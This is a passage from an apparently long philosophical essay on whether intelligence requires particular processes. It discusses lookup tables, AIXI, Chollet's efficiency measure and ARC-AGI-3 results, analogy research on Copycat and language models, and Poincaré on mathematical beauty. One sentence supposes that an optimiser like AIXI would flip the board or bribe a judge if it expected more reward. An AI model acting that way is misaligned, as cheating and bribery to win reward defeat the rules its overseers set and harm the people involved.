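Block replies that his argument only needs the machine to be logically possible, even if nobody could build it. If "intelligent" meant "able to reply sensibly", an unintelligent machine with that ability would be a contradiction, like a married bachelor, and it plainly isn't one. This is a good argument against that definition, but a machine that can't be built doesn't show that a real system that converses well might be a lookup table.

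The lookup-table objection also has little force against an explication, Carnap's term for an exact replacement for a vague concept. Block considers whether a behavioural concept of intelligence might be justified by its fruitfulness, but dismisses the idea because nobody had given a reason to expect the concept to be fruitful. That dismissal was fairer in 1981 than it is now, when researchers compare AI systems mostly by what they can do and use the results to predict what else they can do. Misclassifying a machine that can never exist barely reduces the concept's usefulness for this purpose.

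The size of the table makes behaviour better evidence of what goes on inside a system. A system with limited memory that copes with open-ended conversation can't have stored all its replies, so it must be exploiting regularities. But a table with 100 rows is enough to pass an exam of 100 published questions, so a serious test of intelligence needs questions the system has not seen.

Some researchers have tried to make this part of the definition of intelligence. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon said that the task of intelligence is to avert the exponential explosion of search, in which the number of options multiplies with each further step. Block answers that anyone who adds such a condition has accepted his point that the process matters. He also thinks the condition is ambiguous. If it means avoiding the explosion altogether, humans may fail, and if it means only postponing it for long enough,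 a version of his machine with some memory-saving tricks might pass. Adding the condition does concede Block's point, but the concession is small, because a limit on resources doesn't determine whether a system must use analogies or have a sense of beauty.

Others doubt Block's verdict on the machine itself. *Behaviorism and psychologism* holds that the sign of the machine's lack of intelligence is in its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, questions whether it lacks intelligence. Suppose scientists had a working computer model of a human mind. Automatic rules for speeding up programs could replace more and more of its calculations with stored results until only a table remained. McDermott argues that if the original program was intelligent, the table might be the same intelligence in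 an optimised form with a shorter lifespan.

This makes it harder to dismiss a table as unintelligent merely because it is a table. But a series of small changes can remove a property even if no single change does, as removing grains one by one eventually leaves no heap. The intelligence may also lie in the process that built the table, in which case the finished table only stores the results.

### A table that scores almost as well as AIXI

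A result by Leike and Hutter makes the issue precise for the formal view. They use a version of the Legg-Hutter score in which distant rewards count for less than near ones. They prove (Theorem 11) that for any agent, even an uncomputable one such as AIXI, there is a computable agent whose score is arbitrarily close to that agent's.

The proof uses a lookup table that stores what AIXI would do in every possible situation during the first k steps. After that, the agent repeats one arbitrary action forever. If two agents act the same way for the first k steps, their scores can differ by at most the share of the total weight that falls on later rewards.

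If each step's reward counts for 99% as much as the one before, the share of the total weight left after k steps is 0.99^k, which drops below 0.01 when k reaches 459. A table of AIXI's first 459 moves would therefore score within 0.01 of AIXI on a scale from 0 to 1. Even if the agent could receive only two signals after each action, the table would need about 10^138 rows. The theorem proves that this table exists, but there is no general way to fill it in, because AIXI is uncomputable.

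From step 460 onwards the agent is useless, but by then its actions barely affect the score. The table's finite length doesn't set it apart from intelligent beings, because people can't go on forever either. Block makes this point about his own machine, noting that nobody could pass a conversation test that lasted five hundred years. A defender of the formal view can accept the theorem and consistently call the table intelligent for as long as it lasts, but this departs further from ordinary usage than calling AIXI intelligent does.

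### The Chinese Room is a different charge

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) described a man who knows no Chinese and sits in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He follows the rules for matching symbols with symbols and passes back answers so good that the people outside take him for a fluent speaker. He understands neither the questions nor the answers, and Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

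Searle's objection applies to every program, however sophisticated, whereas Block's is about one crude process. According to the "systems reply", the man in Searle's Chinese room is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and paper, and the whole system does understand Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook, do everything in his head and still understand nothing. Defenders of the reply say that his head would then contain a second system whose understanding he doesn't share.

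Both sides agree on what the room can do, so the argument doesn't bear on whether a formal optimiser can achieve goals. If the argument succeeds, it counts equally against a program that is good at analogies or has a feeling for beauty.

### Natural selection and Yudkowsky's answer

Natural selection is a better test than any imaginary machine because it exists. It has produced eyes, wings, immune systems and human brains, yet few people would call it intelligent. It is not fully a formal optimiser, since it has no model that predicts which mutations will help. Variants arise, and those that leave more offspring become common. So it can't show that a formal optimiser might be unintelligent, but it suggests that impressive results in many domains are not enough for intelligence.

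The AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky gave an influential answer in *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* (2008), whose title is his definition of intelligence. He measures optimisation by ranking all possible outcomes by preference and finding the fraction that are at least as good as the one achieved. Each halving of that fraction counts as one bit, so an outcome in the best 1 in 1,024 counts as 10 bits, and one in the best millionth as about 20. Intelligence then depends on how many bits a process achieves for the resources it uses, and in how many domains it can do this.

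Natural selection hits tiny targets in many domains but is extremely wasteful. Yudkowsky gave an example in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (2007). A new mutation that improves reproduction by 3% has only about a 6% chance of spreading through a population. If it does spread, it takes an average of 768 generations to become universal in a population of 100,000, or about 19,000 years at 25 years a generation.

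The definition has two weaknesses. It requires comparing years, energy, memory and failed attempts, which have no obvious common unit. A device could also have an excellent ratio by achieving a little using almost no resources, so efficiency has to supplement achievement rather than replace it.

People may also deny that natural selection is intelligent because it lacks foresight. An engineer can discard a bad design after imagining it, but natural selection eliminates one only when animals that have it die. This explanation is hard to separate from inefficiency, because foresight is a large part of what makes engineers efficient. We could distinguish the two if a computer ran blind selection so fast that it solved every problem an engineer could, just as quickly. The computer would be intelligent by Yudkowsky's definition. Anyone who still denied that it was intelligent would be treating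 foresight as part of the definition of intelligence.

### Efficient with what?

The AI researcher François Chollet also builds efficiency into the concept. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how little prior knowledge and experience a system needs to learn a new skill. Leaving out some weights, a task contributes the following amount once the system reaches the required level of skill:

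generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

- Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the training examples do not supply.
- Priors are the share of the solution that the system contained before it began to learn the task.
- Experience is the relevant information that it took from practice.

The overall measure averages these contributions over a chosen range of tasks. Suppose a task has a generalisation difficulty of 0.6. A learner with priors of 0.1 and experience of 0.2 scores 0.6 ÷ 0.3, or 2. A table that contains the whole solution from the start has priors of 1 and scores only 0.6, even if it performs just as well. Chollet's measure therefore explains what is wrong with Block's machine without relying on intuitions about toasters. Like the Legg-Hutter score, however, it has the drawback of depending on a reference machine, because Chollet defines these quantities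 by the lengths of programs.

The computer scientist Pei Wang defines intelligence more strictly, as the capacity of a system to adapt to its environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. Such a system has limited memory, must respond in time, and must accept tasks its designers did not foresee. AIXI does not meet this definition because it assumes unlimited computation.

Chollet's measure does not exclude AIXI in this way. Its formula includes information but not computing time, which Chollet mentions only as a possible addition. An agent that considers every computable hypothesis learns a great deal from each observation, so on a suitable reference machine AIXI could be very efficient by Chollet's measure even though, by Wang's standard, it wastes an infinite amount of computing time.

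Legg and Hutter deliberately left resource limits out of their definition of intelligence because they think adding them is either superfluous or wrong. If every possible agent has limited resources, there is no need to include the limits in the definition. If someone found a way to compute without limits and built a machine that could solve any problem, Legg and Hutter think it would be perverse to call the machine unintelligent because unlimited computation made the problems easy. They also imagine a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a human, and argue that nobody would call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

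The rat seems to show that efficiency is irrelevant, and natural selection seems to show that it matters. Both reactions make sense if what people care about is economy of experience. The rat needs as many examples as a human does, and the size of its brain makes no difference to that. Natural selection needs millions of failures to find what a good engineer might see after a few. This favours Chollet's kind of efficiency over Wang's as part of the meaning of the word. Economy in computing is still required in practice for any machine that people can build. (How people cope with limited time and memory belongs with the question of whether intelligence requires human-style rationality.)

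### What the ARC-AGI results show

Chollet designed a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI, to test his idea. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, uses small video games instead. The player gets a 64-by-64 grid of colours and a list of legal actions, but no rules or stated goal (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The score compares the player's number of actions with a human baseline, so a player that solves a game by trying everything scores lower.

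The best verified score was 0.51% in March and 7.78% in July. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of up to 99.9%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the results the organisers released on 4 December.

| Model | Results released in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4 December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
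| GPT-6.2 Astra | 4 December | 70.3% | 100% |

A harness is the software that passes observations to the model and stores its notes. The standard harness keeps only the notes the model chooses to write, and Claude Fable 5.2 led on it with 81.2%. The provider's version also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that changing these two settings tripled an earlier OpenAI model's score. The score therefore measures a model together with its memory system. This problem is less serious than it sounds, because a person who forgot their own reasoning after every move would also do badly.

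The most relevant finding is that GPT-6 Astra, with the provider's harness, needed less experience than the human baseline. It took fewer actions on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline at the median number of actions among those who completed a level. The organisers had expected people to stay ahead of machines in this kind of efficiency. They report that brute-force methods still need many more actions.

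Neither a lookup table nor blind search explains this result. The games were outside the public set, and the model used too few actions to have tried everything. It kept notes on objects, rules and plans in a compact notation it made up as it played. In a separate trial where it could run code, it wrote a route-finding program for a maze game, then added combat rules and a model of the moving guards, and checked its predictions against what happened. It did use search, but as one of the tools it built, and it ran the search inside a model of the game that it had worked out itself.

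The action count leaves out everything a model learned before the game began. Chollet's formula would lower a language model's score for whatever in its vast training data helps with such games, though it would also lower people's scores for what evolution and childhood gave them. Nobody has calculated either adjustment. There is a little evidence from ARC-AGI-2, an older set of grid puzzles, on which Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69%. Much larger systems scored far higher, up to 91.25% in the competition that ended in December, so prior training probably still contributes a lot to high scores.

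The number of actions also doesn't measure energy or money. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run cost nearly $19,000. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game before bonuses, and estimates that the energy their brains used would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game as electricity. Costs are falling, however. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that reached 75.56% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3 in nine hours on a single graphics card. Within these games, AI now needs less experience than the typical human player but still uses far more energy. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize does not regard success at them as proof of general intelligence.

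### Who formulates the problem?

A deeper objection to brute force, made in an essay on artificial souls in the magazine Aeon, is that solving a well-defined problem is often easier than deciding what the problem is. DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of proteins, but only after scientists had decided how to represent the task. With composing jazz or finding happiness, it isn't even clear at the start what would count as success.

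The essay's main target is Solomonoff induction, the prediction method on which AIXI depends. This method treats all experience as one string of binary digits and considers every program that could have produced it. Each program is a hypothesis about everything at once and isn't divided into beliefs about, say, water or proteins that a thinker could revise one at a time. The method also never has to invent a hypothesis, as Einstein had to with general relativity, because every hypothesis it can use is available from the start.

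The essay proposes three capacities that brute force lacks. Wisdom is the ability to direct one's other abilities, and includes treating the understanding of a problem as itself a problem. Creativity is the ability to invent rules instead of following them. Autonomy is the ability to question one's own motives.

AIXI's defenders say it is an ideal for real systems to approximate, not a practical method. The essay mentions this answer but considers it beside the point, since an ideal that leaves out formulation is a bad ideal. But AIXI leaves out formulation only because it doesn't need it. People divide the world into reusable concepts because they can't consider every complete hypothesis, and they reformulate a problem when their first description makes the search too hard. An agent with unlimited computing power has neither difficulty. Wisdom and creativity, in the essay's sense, therefore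 seem to be practical requirements for intelligence, not part of its definition.

The essay remarks that AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, would never think of flipping the board or bribing a judge. That is true, but the limitation comes from AlphaZero's world model, which contains only legal moves, and not from optimisation itself. AIXI would consider both actions if they were available to it, and would do either if it expected more reward that way.

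The objection is stronger when it concerns the objective. AIXI can discover what earns reward, but somebody has to arrange for good jazz to earn more reward than bad jazz, which requires deciding, at least in part, what good jazz is. No amount of computing removes that step. This leads to a separate dispute about autonomy, over whether an intelligent system must be able to choose its own ends.

Real systems now do some of the work that, according to the essay, brute force skips. ARC-AGI-3 players must work out the goal and choose their own way of describing the game, and the best models do both. OpenAI also reports that its GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing question about networks. Old conjectures are often solved only after someone restates them. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, was proved after mathematicians turned it into a question about elliptic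 curves. A model that solves such a problem has very probably done some restating itself.

People still posed the conjecture, and they wrote each game with a goal to find. Faisal reports that the ARC Prize organisers describe the mathematical successes of 2026 similarly, as showing an ability to work exhaustively through open problems once someone has formalised them. They plan to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

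## Does intelligence require analogy?

People often get new ideas by borrowing old ones from another subject. In *Analogy*, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025) names Kepler and Maxwell as scientists who often thought this way. People still reason about electric current by comparing it with flowing water. The definition of a formal optimiser includes no step for making such comparisons. Either this is a serious gap, or the optimiser gets the same benefit by other means.

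### Two accounts of analogy

In Gentner's structure-mapping theory, an analogy matches the relations between things, even if the things themselves don't look alike. For example, water in a pipe is analogous to current in a wire because a difference in pressure makes water flow the way a difference in voltage makes current flow, and a narrow pipe restricts water the way a thin wire restricts current.

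Using an analogy takes three steps. A person first recalls a familiar case. They then match each of its elements to a single element of the new case, and carry over what they know about the familiar case that fits the shared relations. For example, someone who knows that a narrow pipe carries less water can infer that a thin wire will carry less current. Finally, the person checks the inference, because an analogy can mislead. When matching, people prefer connected relations, such as a chain of causes, to isolated resemblances, such as pipes and wires both being long.

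People are much better at seeing how two cases correspond than at recalling the right case. Gentner describes an experiment by Trench and Minervino in which participants had to argue for a course of action using an analogy. The situation had the same structure as the plot of a popular film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. 70% of participants used the film when the situation also resembled it on the surface, compared with 30% when only the structure matched. Experts recall structurally similar cases more reliably within their own field.

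In *Presidential Lectures*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter calls analogy "everything, or very nearly so". He argues that every concept is a bundle of analogies and that thinking consists of moving from one bundle to another. One example is the word "shadow". People speak of the rain shadow behind a mountain range, and could call the green patch under a tree after a snowfall a snow shadow. A war also casts a kind of shadow, because the people it killed had no descendants. In each case an obstacle interrupts a flow and leaves a gap behind it, even though the cases have no physical feature in common.

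Hofstadter extends this to the simplest acts of recognition. No new chair is exactly like any earlier one, so calling it a chair means matching it inexactly to something in memory, which he considers an analogy. Solving for Pattern's *Hofstadter* (2013) quotes a later book's thesis that there is no thought without concepts and no concepts without analogies. He admits that the view may be overambitious and even "somewhat wrong".

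The argument is hard to refute partly because it uses the word "analogy" so broadly. If recognising a chair is an analogy, then so is nearly every case of generalising from experience, including a spam filter's classification of a new email. Few people would deny that intelligence requires generalisation, and a formal optimiser that learns can generalise. Structure mapping is a narrower ability, so the claim that intelligence requires it is stronger and could more easily be false.

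### If abc becomes abd, what does xyz become?

Hofstadter invented a set of letter puzzles to study analogy, and he and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell wrote a program called Copycat to solve them. Mitchell (2001), in *Analogy-Making as a Complex Adaptive System*, gives the basic puzzle: if abc changes to abd, what should ijk change to? Nearly everyone says ijl, because they see the change as replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. "Replace the last letter with d" fits the example equally well and gives ijd, but almost nobody prefers it. For iijjkk, most people say iijjll. They apply the rule to the last group of letters instead of the last letter, and Mitchell calls this shift from letter to group conceptual slippage.

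The puzzle becomes harder with xyz, because no letter comes after z. Most people go back to the start of the alphabet and answer xya. Mitchell and Hofstadter ruled this out because they wanted to see what a solver does when its first idea fails.

| Answer | Rule |
|---|---|
| xyy | Replace the last letter with the one before it, since none comes after |
| xyd | Replace the last letter with d |
| wyz | Replace the first letter with the one before it |

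The rule for wyz makes sense because abc is at the beginning of the alphabet and xyz is at the end. The two strings are mirror images, so a corresponds to z and c to x. "Last" therefore becomes "first", and "next" becomes "previous".

This works well because a single operation maps the whole example onto the new case. Replacing each letter with its opposite in the alphabet (a with z, b with y, c with x, d with w) and reversing the order turns abc into xyz and abd into wyz.

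The answer xyd copies the letter d from the example, where it mattered only because it comes after c, a relation that has nothing to do with xyz. In wyz, w has the same role that d had, because each is the next letter moving away from the end of the alphabet where its string sits. Mitchell reports that many people regard wyz as a real insight, including people who didn't think of it themselves. It seems deeper because it preserves more of the relations in the example and because all of its changes follow from one idea. But xyd also follows a rule that fits the example, so wyz isn't the only correct answer.

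Copycat looks for such answers without trying every possibility. Many small pieces of code propose links and groups among the letters, and the program spends more effort on those that fit together. A network of concepts records which ideas currently seem relevant and how easily one can replace another. A number called the temperature measures how disorganised the program's current description is. The program chooses largely at random while the temperature is high, and its choices become more predictable as a coherent description forms. Mitchell explains that the program works this way because excluding ideas in advance would lose the surprising ones, while giving every idea equal attention would take too long.

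Mitchell's results with the program Copycat show that finding a good analogy and rating it are different abilities. She ran the program 1,000 times on this puzzle: if abc becomes abd, what does mrrjjj become? It produced mrrkkk 705 times and mrrjjjj only 42 times. The rarer answer depends on noticing that the groups contain one, two and three letters, so three should become four. But its average final temperature was 21, compared with 43 for mrrkkk, and a lower temperature means a better answer by the program's own measure.

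### Would a formal optimiser lack analogy?

AIXI has no counterpart to Copycat's network of concepts and never searches its memory for a similar case. But it gives more weight to environments with short programs, and this preference can replace much of what those mechanisms do. When two situations share a structure, a joint description is shorter than two separate descriptions because it includes the structure only once.

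Suppose the rules of a water system take 100 bits to state and the details of its pipes take 20, and that an electrical circuit has the same rules and another 20 bits of detail. Describing the two systems separately takes 240 bits. Describing them together takes 145, if 5 bits are enough to specify that the same rules apply to the circuit with the parts renamed.

This saving lets the agent learn faster. Suppose AIXI already knows the water system and has just encountered the circuit. Describing the circuit as "the same rules again" takes 5 bits, so that hypothesis starts with a weight of about 1/32, and all the possible new sets of rules together have at most the other 31/32. If each yes-or-no observation that the old rules predict correctly removes about half the weight of the new ones, after 15 observations the old rules outweigh the new ones by about 1,000 to 1. Learning 100 bits of unfamiliar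 rules would take at least 100 such observations. AIXI has used one case to draw conclusions about another, which is the purpose of an analogy.

The three-part definition of a formal optimiser does not guarantee this benefit. An optimiser would not get it if it never updated its world model, or if its reference machine required long descriptions of shared structure.

Antoine Cornuéjols (1996), in *Analogy as Minimization of Description Length*, applied the idea to Copycat's puzzles. He proposed that the best analogy is the one with the shortest total description. For the answer iijjll, the description has four parts:

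- The pattern of abc, which is three successive letters read from left to right, takes 8.00 bits.
- The change from abc to abd, which replaces the rightmost letter with its successor, takes 1.58 bits.
- Turning single letters into pairs takes 4.70 bits.
- Starting from i instead of a takes 5.70 bits.

The total is 20 bits. The more literal answer, iijjkl, takes 23.3 bits. Each extra bit halves the weight of a description, so under the theory this answer is about ten times less probable.

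Cornuéjols acknowledged that the comparison with people's answers was inconclusive. When the string to change was xcg, 43 of 49 people gave the answer with the shortest description, xch. But for iijjkk, his table shows that all 26 people gave iijjkl, which has a longer description, and only one gave iijjll (people could give several answers). This conflicts with Mitchell's statement that most people say iijjll.

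*A complexity based approach for solving Hofstadter's analogies* (Murena, Dessalles and Cornuéjols, 2017) uses a small programming language to measure how long a description each answer to a letter-string puzzle needs, and compares these lengths with the choices of 68 participants. In most of the puzzles, the most popular answer had a shorter description than the runner-up. When asked what ijk becomes if abc becomes abd, 93% of people chose ijl, which takes 37 bits to describe, and 2.9% chose ijd, which takes 38.

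The puzzle with xyz was one of the exceptions. For that puzzle, 85% of people chose xya, which took 40 bits, although the runner-up took only 34. (The table prints the runner-up as IJD, presumably a misprint for XYD.) Returning to the start of the alphabet takes extra bits in this language but comes naturally to people. The table lists only the two most common answers to each puzzle, and wyz was not one of the two for xyz.

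A preference for short descriptions therefore doesn't automatically lead to the deeper answer. If a language has a short term for "opposite", then wyz also has a short description, because all its changes follow from that concept. If each change has to be stated separately, xyd probably has the shorter description. The preferred answer depends on the description language, which is a small-scale version of the reference machine problem.

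The method has been useful outside puzzles. *Solving analogies on words based on minimal complexity transformation* uses it to work out word endings, as when a student who knows that Latin *rosa* becomes *rosam* infers that *vita* becomes *vitam*. According to *A Neural Approach for Detecting Morphological Analogies* (2021), the method did better than two rivals on a standard data set.

### What a defender of Hofstadter would still miss

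In these studies, people chose how to describe the problems, which Hofstadter considers the most important part of the work. Cornuéjols translated each puzzle by hand into terms such as "group" and "successor" before counting bits. Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992), in *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*, had already criticised artificial intelligence research for starting from hand-coded descriptions. Matching a solar system to an atom is easy once someone has described both as small bodies circling a central attractor. The hard part is finding that description among everything else one could say about planets and electrons. Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*, note that critics make the same complaint about structure mapping.

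In theory, this objection doesn't apply to AIXI, which starts from raw observations rather than concepts supplied by a programmer. But AIXI finds short descriptions by considering every program, which no real machine can do. Murena and colleagues leave open how a real solver would generate each step towards a short description. Copycat was an attempt to answer that question, though only for strings of letters. The objection is therefore a good one against any claim that compression explains how a practical system makes analogies, but it gives little reason to doubt that an ideal optimiser would benefit from them.

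A defender might also point out that people make analogies without being asked to. Hofstadter describes everyday thought as a "nonrandom stroll through long-term memory", in which a perception brings back a memory, which then changes what the person perceives next. He denies that this is problem-solving. A formal optimiser would make a comparison only if that improved its expected score. But if this kind of thinking sometimes produces valuable ideas, an optimiser with limited resources has a reason to do it too. If it never does, a system could achieve its goals without it, though it may still be an important part of human life.

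### Early tests of language models

Language models provide a different kind of evidence, because their designers gave them no special mechanism for analogy. If learning to predict text is enough to produce analogical ability, a system can acquire it as a by-product of pursuing another objective.

Early results on analogy in language models are now mainly of historical interest. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Webb, Holyoak and Lu gave GPT-3 a new set of letter-string puzzles and compared it with 57 undergraduates. Some puzzles required applying a change in letters to groups of letters, numbers or real-world concepts. GPT-3 did better than the average student on most of the puzzles. It also did well on verbal analogies and on grids of digits with a missing entry.

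Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell suspected that the models were relying on familiar formats. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), they altered the tasks in ways that shouldn't matter to anyone who understood them. According to the University of Amsterdam's summary, the GPT models did much worse on the grids when the missing number was in a different position, while people had no difficulty. In story analogies, GPT-4 tended to choose whichever answer came first, and rewording the stories affected GPT-4 more than it affected people.

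Musker and colleagues compare people's and models' scores on the simplest letter strings. People gave the expected answer 20% to 80% of the time across the conditions of the first study, and 50% to 100% of the time in the second. The models ranged from 10% to 100% across both studies. The difference between the two groups of people shows that these scores depend a good deal on the participants and the instructions.

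Musker and colleagues also ran their own tests with 194 students, most of them undergraduates, and several models. One puzzle paired animals with rows of symbols. A horse had four asterisks, while an ant had six exclamation marks and a chicken had two. To answer correctly that a human gets two asterisks, the solver had to work out that the number of symbols matched the number of legs and that asterisks meant mammals. This required choosing two relevant facts from everything one knows about animals, which is close to the step that Hofstadter accused other researchers of skipping. On puzzles of this type, the best model did at least as well as people in every condition, and better on the puzzles that combined two rules.

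On another set of puzzles, which paired words such as "square" and "circle" with patterns of letters, the leading models did about as well as people until the researchers changed the order of the rows, which lowered the models' scores but not people's. When the researchers replaced the meaningful words with unrelated ones, so that only the letter patterns mattered, people's scores dropped by about 15 percentage points and GPT-4's by up to 60. Musker and colleagues conclude that the models show one possible way to produce such reasoning, but probably not the way people do it. This is some evidence that intelligence does not require the human method of analogy, even if it requires the ability.

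### Word analogies in 2026

*Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (Liu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026, last revised in August) compares the quality of analogies produced by people and by language models. It uses 846 problems of the form "A is to B as C is to what?" People had supplied 26,265 answers for an earlier study, and six language models each answered every problem 40 times, adding another 203,040. The researchers recruited 390 people to rate, from 1 to 7, how similar the relation between C and the answer was to the relation between A and B, and excluded the 13% who failed attention checks.

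| Model | Average rating compared with people, all answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | +0.18 |
| o4-mini | +0.17 |
| Qwen3-235B | +0.15 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.13 |
| Gemma-3-27B | +0.08 |
| Qwen3-32B | +0.006 (not significant) |

Five of the six models therefore beat people, but by small margins on a seven-point scale. Some of their best answers were ones no person had given. For "enigma is to puzzlement as explosion is to what?", models answered "shock", which raters scored 6.38, while the best human answer, "chaos", scored 5.62.

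The models' advantage over people disappeared when Liu and colleagues compared only the most frequent answer to each problem. No model was significantly better than people, and two, Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B, were slightly worse. The most frequent answers made up 85% of the models' responses but only 64% of people's. The models did better on average because people gave many weak answers. Part of this difference may arise because the researchers sampled the open models in a way that excluded their least likely words.

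The study mainly tested an old theory that if each word is a point in a space of meanings, a good analogy should form a parallelogram, with the step from C to the answer matching the step from A to B. "Man" to "woman" should be the same step as "king" to "queen". Earlier research had found that people's answers better fitted a cruder rule, choosing a word close to C. Liu and colleagues confirmed this for the full range of answers, from models as well as people. But raters preferred answers that came closer to a parallelogram, and closeness to C did not help explain why they preferred the models' answers. People seem to recognise better analogies than they usually produce, much as Copycat did with mrrjjjj.

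The parallelograms were in a separate map of word meanings, not inside the language models. Measurements of the models' internal activity predicted the ratings much less well. A system can therefore produce answers with the right structure even if researchers can't find that structure inside it in the form the theory describes.

### Finding relations and misapplying them

In *The Curious Case of Analogies*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) examined how language models represent relations internally. Information about the relation passed through a model's middle and upper layers when it solved an analogy, and was often missing when it failed. Models also sometimes represented a relation but failed to apply it to new things, which Lee and colleagues describe as a difference from people. Copying internal activity to critical points in the text repaired some of these failures, which suggests that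 the models' answers depend on this information rather than merely correlating with it. When models solved story analogies, their internal representations of the two stories also tended to be closely aligned, as structure mapping would predict.

Another weakness appears when there are several analogies to choose from. *Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?* gave 199 business students and eight language models two stories and then a problem to solve. In one story, a doctor treats a tumour by splitting a beam of radiation into several weaker ones that meet at the target. The same solution worked for a problem about supplying a factory. The other story, about dolphins, illustrated survivorship bias (judging from only the cases that survive to be counted) and matched a problem about personnel. Some participants received a hint that one of the stories would help.

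With the hint, 8.7% of the students solved the factory problem and 37% solved the personnel problem. Models trained to reason step by step solved at least 60%. People took only 20% to 40% of their chances to use a relevant story, but 70% to 75% of the stories they used were relevant. With the hint, the models almost never missed a relevant story, but they often used an irrelevant one too. In one typical error, a model took the doctor's split beam as a reason to design separate training programmes for each department, which was sensible in itself but missed the survivorship bias.

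The models in this experiment ranged from GPT-4 to o3-mini, so the percentages are weak evidence about the systems of late 2026. The hint may also have led the models to claim an analogy whether or not they needed one. The type of error is still informative, because the models had analogies but were bad at rejecting false ones, which is the last of Gentner's three steps. An optimiser with a good world model can do this naturally, since a false analogy leads to wrong predictions. In the example of the water system and the circuit, AIXI would drop the old rules as soon as the circuit clearly broke them.

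### Required in practice

The evidence does not support defining intelligence as requiring structure mapping. Gentner describes a test in which apes and children had to find a hidden reward by using the matching position in a second set of containers. Chimpanzees, bonobos and four-year-olds succeeded when only visual lines connected the containers, while gorillas, orangutans and three-year-olds needed a physical connection, such as a tube. Few people would say that three-year-olds lack intelligence. A machine with a complete and exact model of the world and unlimited computing power could also solve each new problem from first principles, without comparing it to anything. As Legg and Hutter argued, it would be perverse to call such a machine unintelligent.

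Real systems have neither advantage. They almost never meet the same situation twice, and they don't get enough experience to learn each one from scratch. In the example above, recognising the old rules cut the number of observations needed from at least 100 to about 15, and the reduction grows with the complexity of the rules. A system with limited data that does well across many tasks must therefore reuse structure from one task in another. The models that did well on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games presumably did this, because they took too few actions to have learned everything about each game by playing it. In this sense, intelligence requires analogy in practice. No experiment has yet compared two systems that differ only in whether they can draw analogies, so the case rests mainly on this argument about limited experience, with some support from the repairs that Lee and colleagues made.

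The way people make analogies is largely a human habit. People rely on surface resemblance to recall a similar case, and they settle for words that only roughly fit. Ordinary competence does not require brilliant comparisons between distant subjects, since 70% of the people in the film experiment missed the analogy when nothing on the surface pointed to it. Such comparisons may matter more for discovery, where nobody has yet described the problem in terms that make the right analogy obvious.

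## Does intelligence require a sense of beauty?

Someone working on an open problem can usually think of far more ideas than they have time to pursue, and many mathematicians say that beauty helps them choose. Quanta Magazine's *Mathematical Beauty, Truth and Proof in the Age of AI* (2025) describes the best proofs as works of art, elegant as well as rigorous. The mathematician John von Neumann wrote in 1947 that mathematical ideas start from experience but then develop under "almost entirely aesthetical motivations" (quoted in *Will Machines Have Good Mathematical Taste?*). If he was right, a formal optimiser might be bad at some of the work for which people most admire intelligence.

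The phrase "a sense of beauty" covers three things. The first is a feeling, such as the pleasure of following an elegant proof. Whether a machine could have this feeling is a question about consciousness. The second is human taste, the ability to identify what people find beautiful. Software that predicted from a chemical analysis which wines critics would praise would match human taste without enjoying anything. The third could be called a selection signal, which is anything inside a system that marks some ideas as worth more effort before it is clear whether they will work. A chess program that abandons a line of play because the position scores badly has a selection signal, but it doesn't assess whether the game is beautiful.

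### Poincaré's sieve

The classic account of beauty as a practical tool is Poincaré's *L'Invention Mathématique*, a chapter of his 1908 book *Science and Method*. Anyone can combine known mathematical facts in new ways, but nearly all the combinations are worthless, so inventing something mostly means choosing well. Poincaré noticed that the worthless combinations hardly ever occur to good mathematicians, so something must sort the combinations before the mathematician is aware of them.

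His evidence was his own experience. In an episode that Bayesian Spectacles' *Henri Poincaré* quotes, he gave up on some problems in arithmetic and went to the seaside. While he was walking on a bluff, it occurred to him that certain transformations in arithmetic were identical to those of non-Euclidean geometry, a subject he had not suspected of having any connection with the problems. He explained such moments in four steps:

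1. Conscious work on a problem picks out the relevant ideas and sets them in motion.
2. An unconscious process combines these ideas in great numbers, more or less blindly.
3. Aesthetic feeling responds to the few harmonious combinations, and only those reach awareness.
4. Conscious work checks the result and fills in the details.

Poincaré called a combination "harmonious" if the mind can take in the whole without effort while still seeing the parts. He thought the order that makes such combinations pleasing also makes them useful, because an orderly whole suggests a general law.

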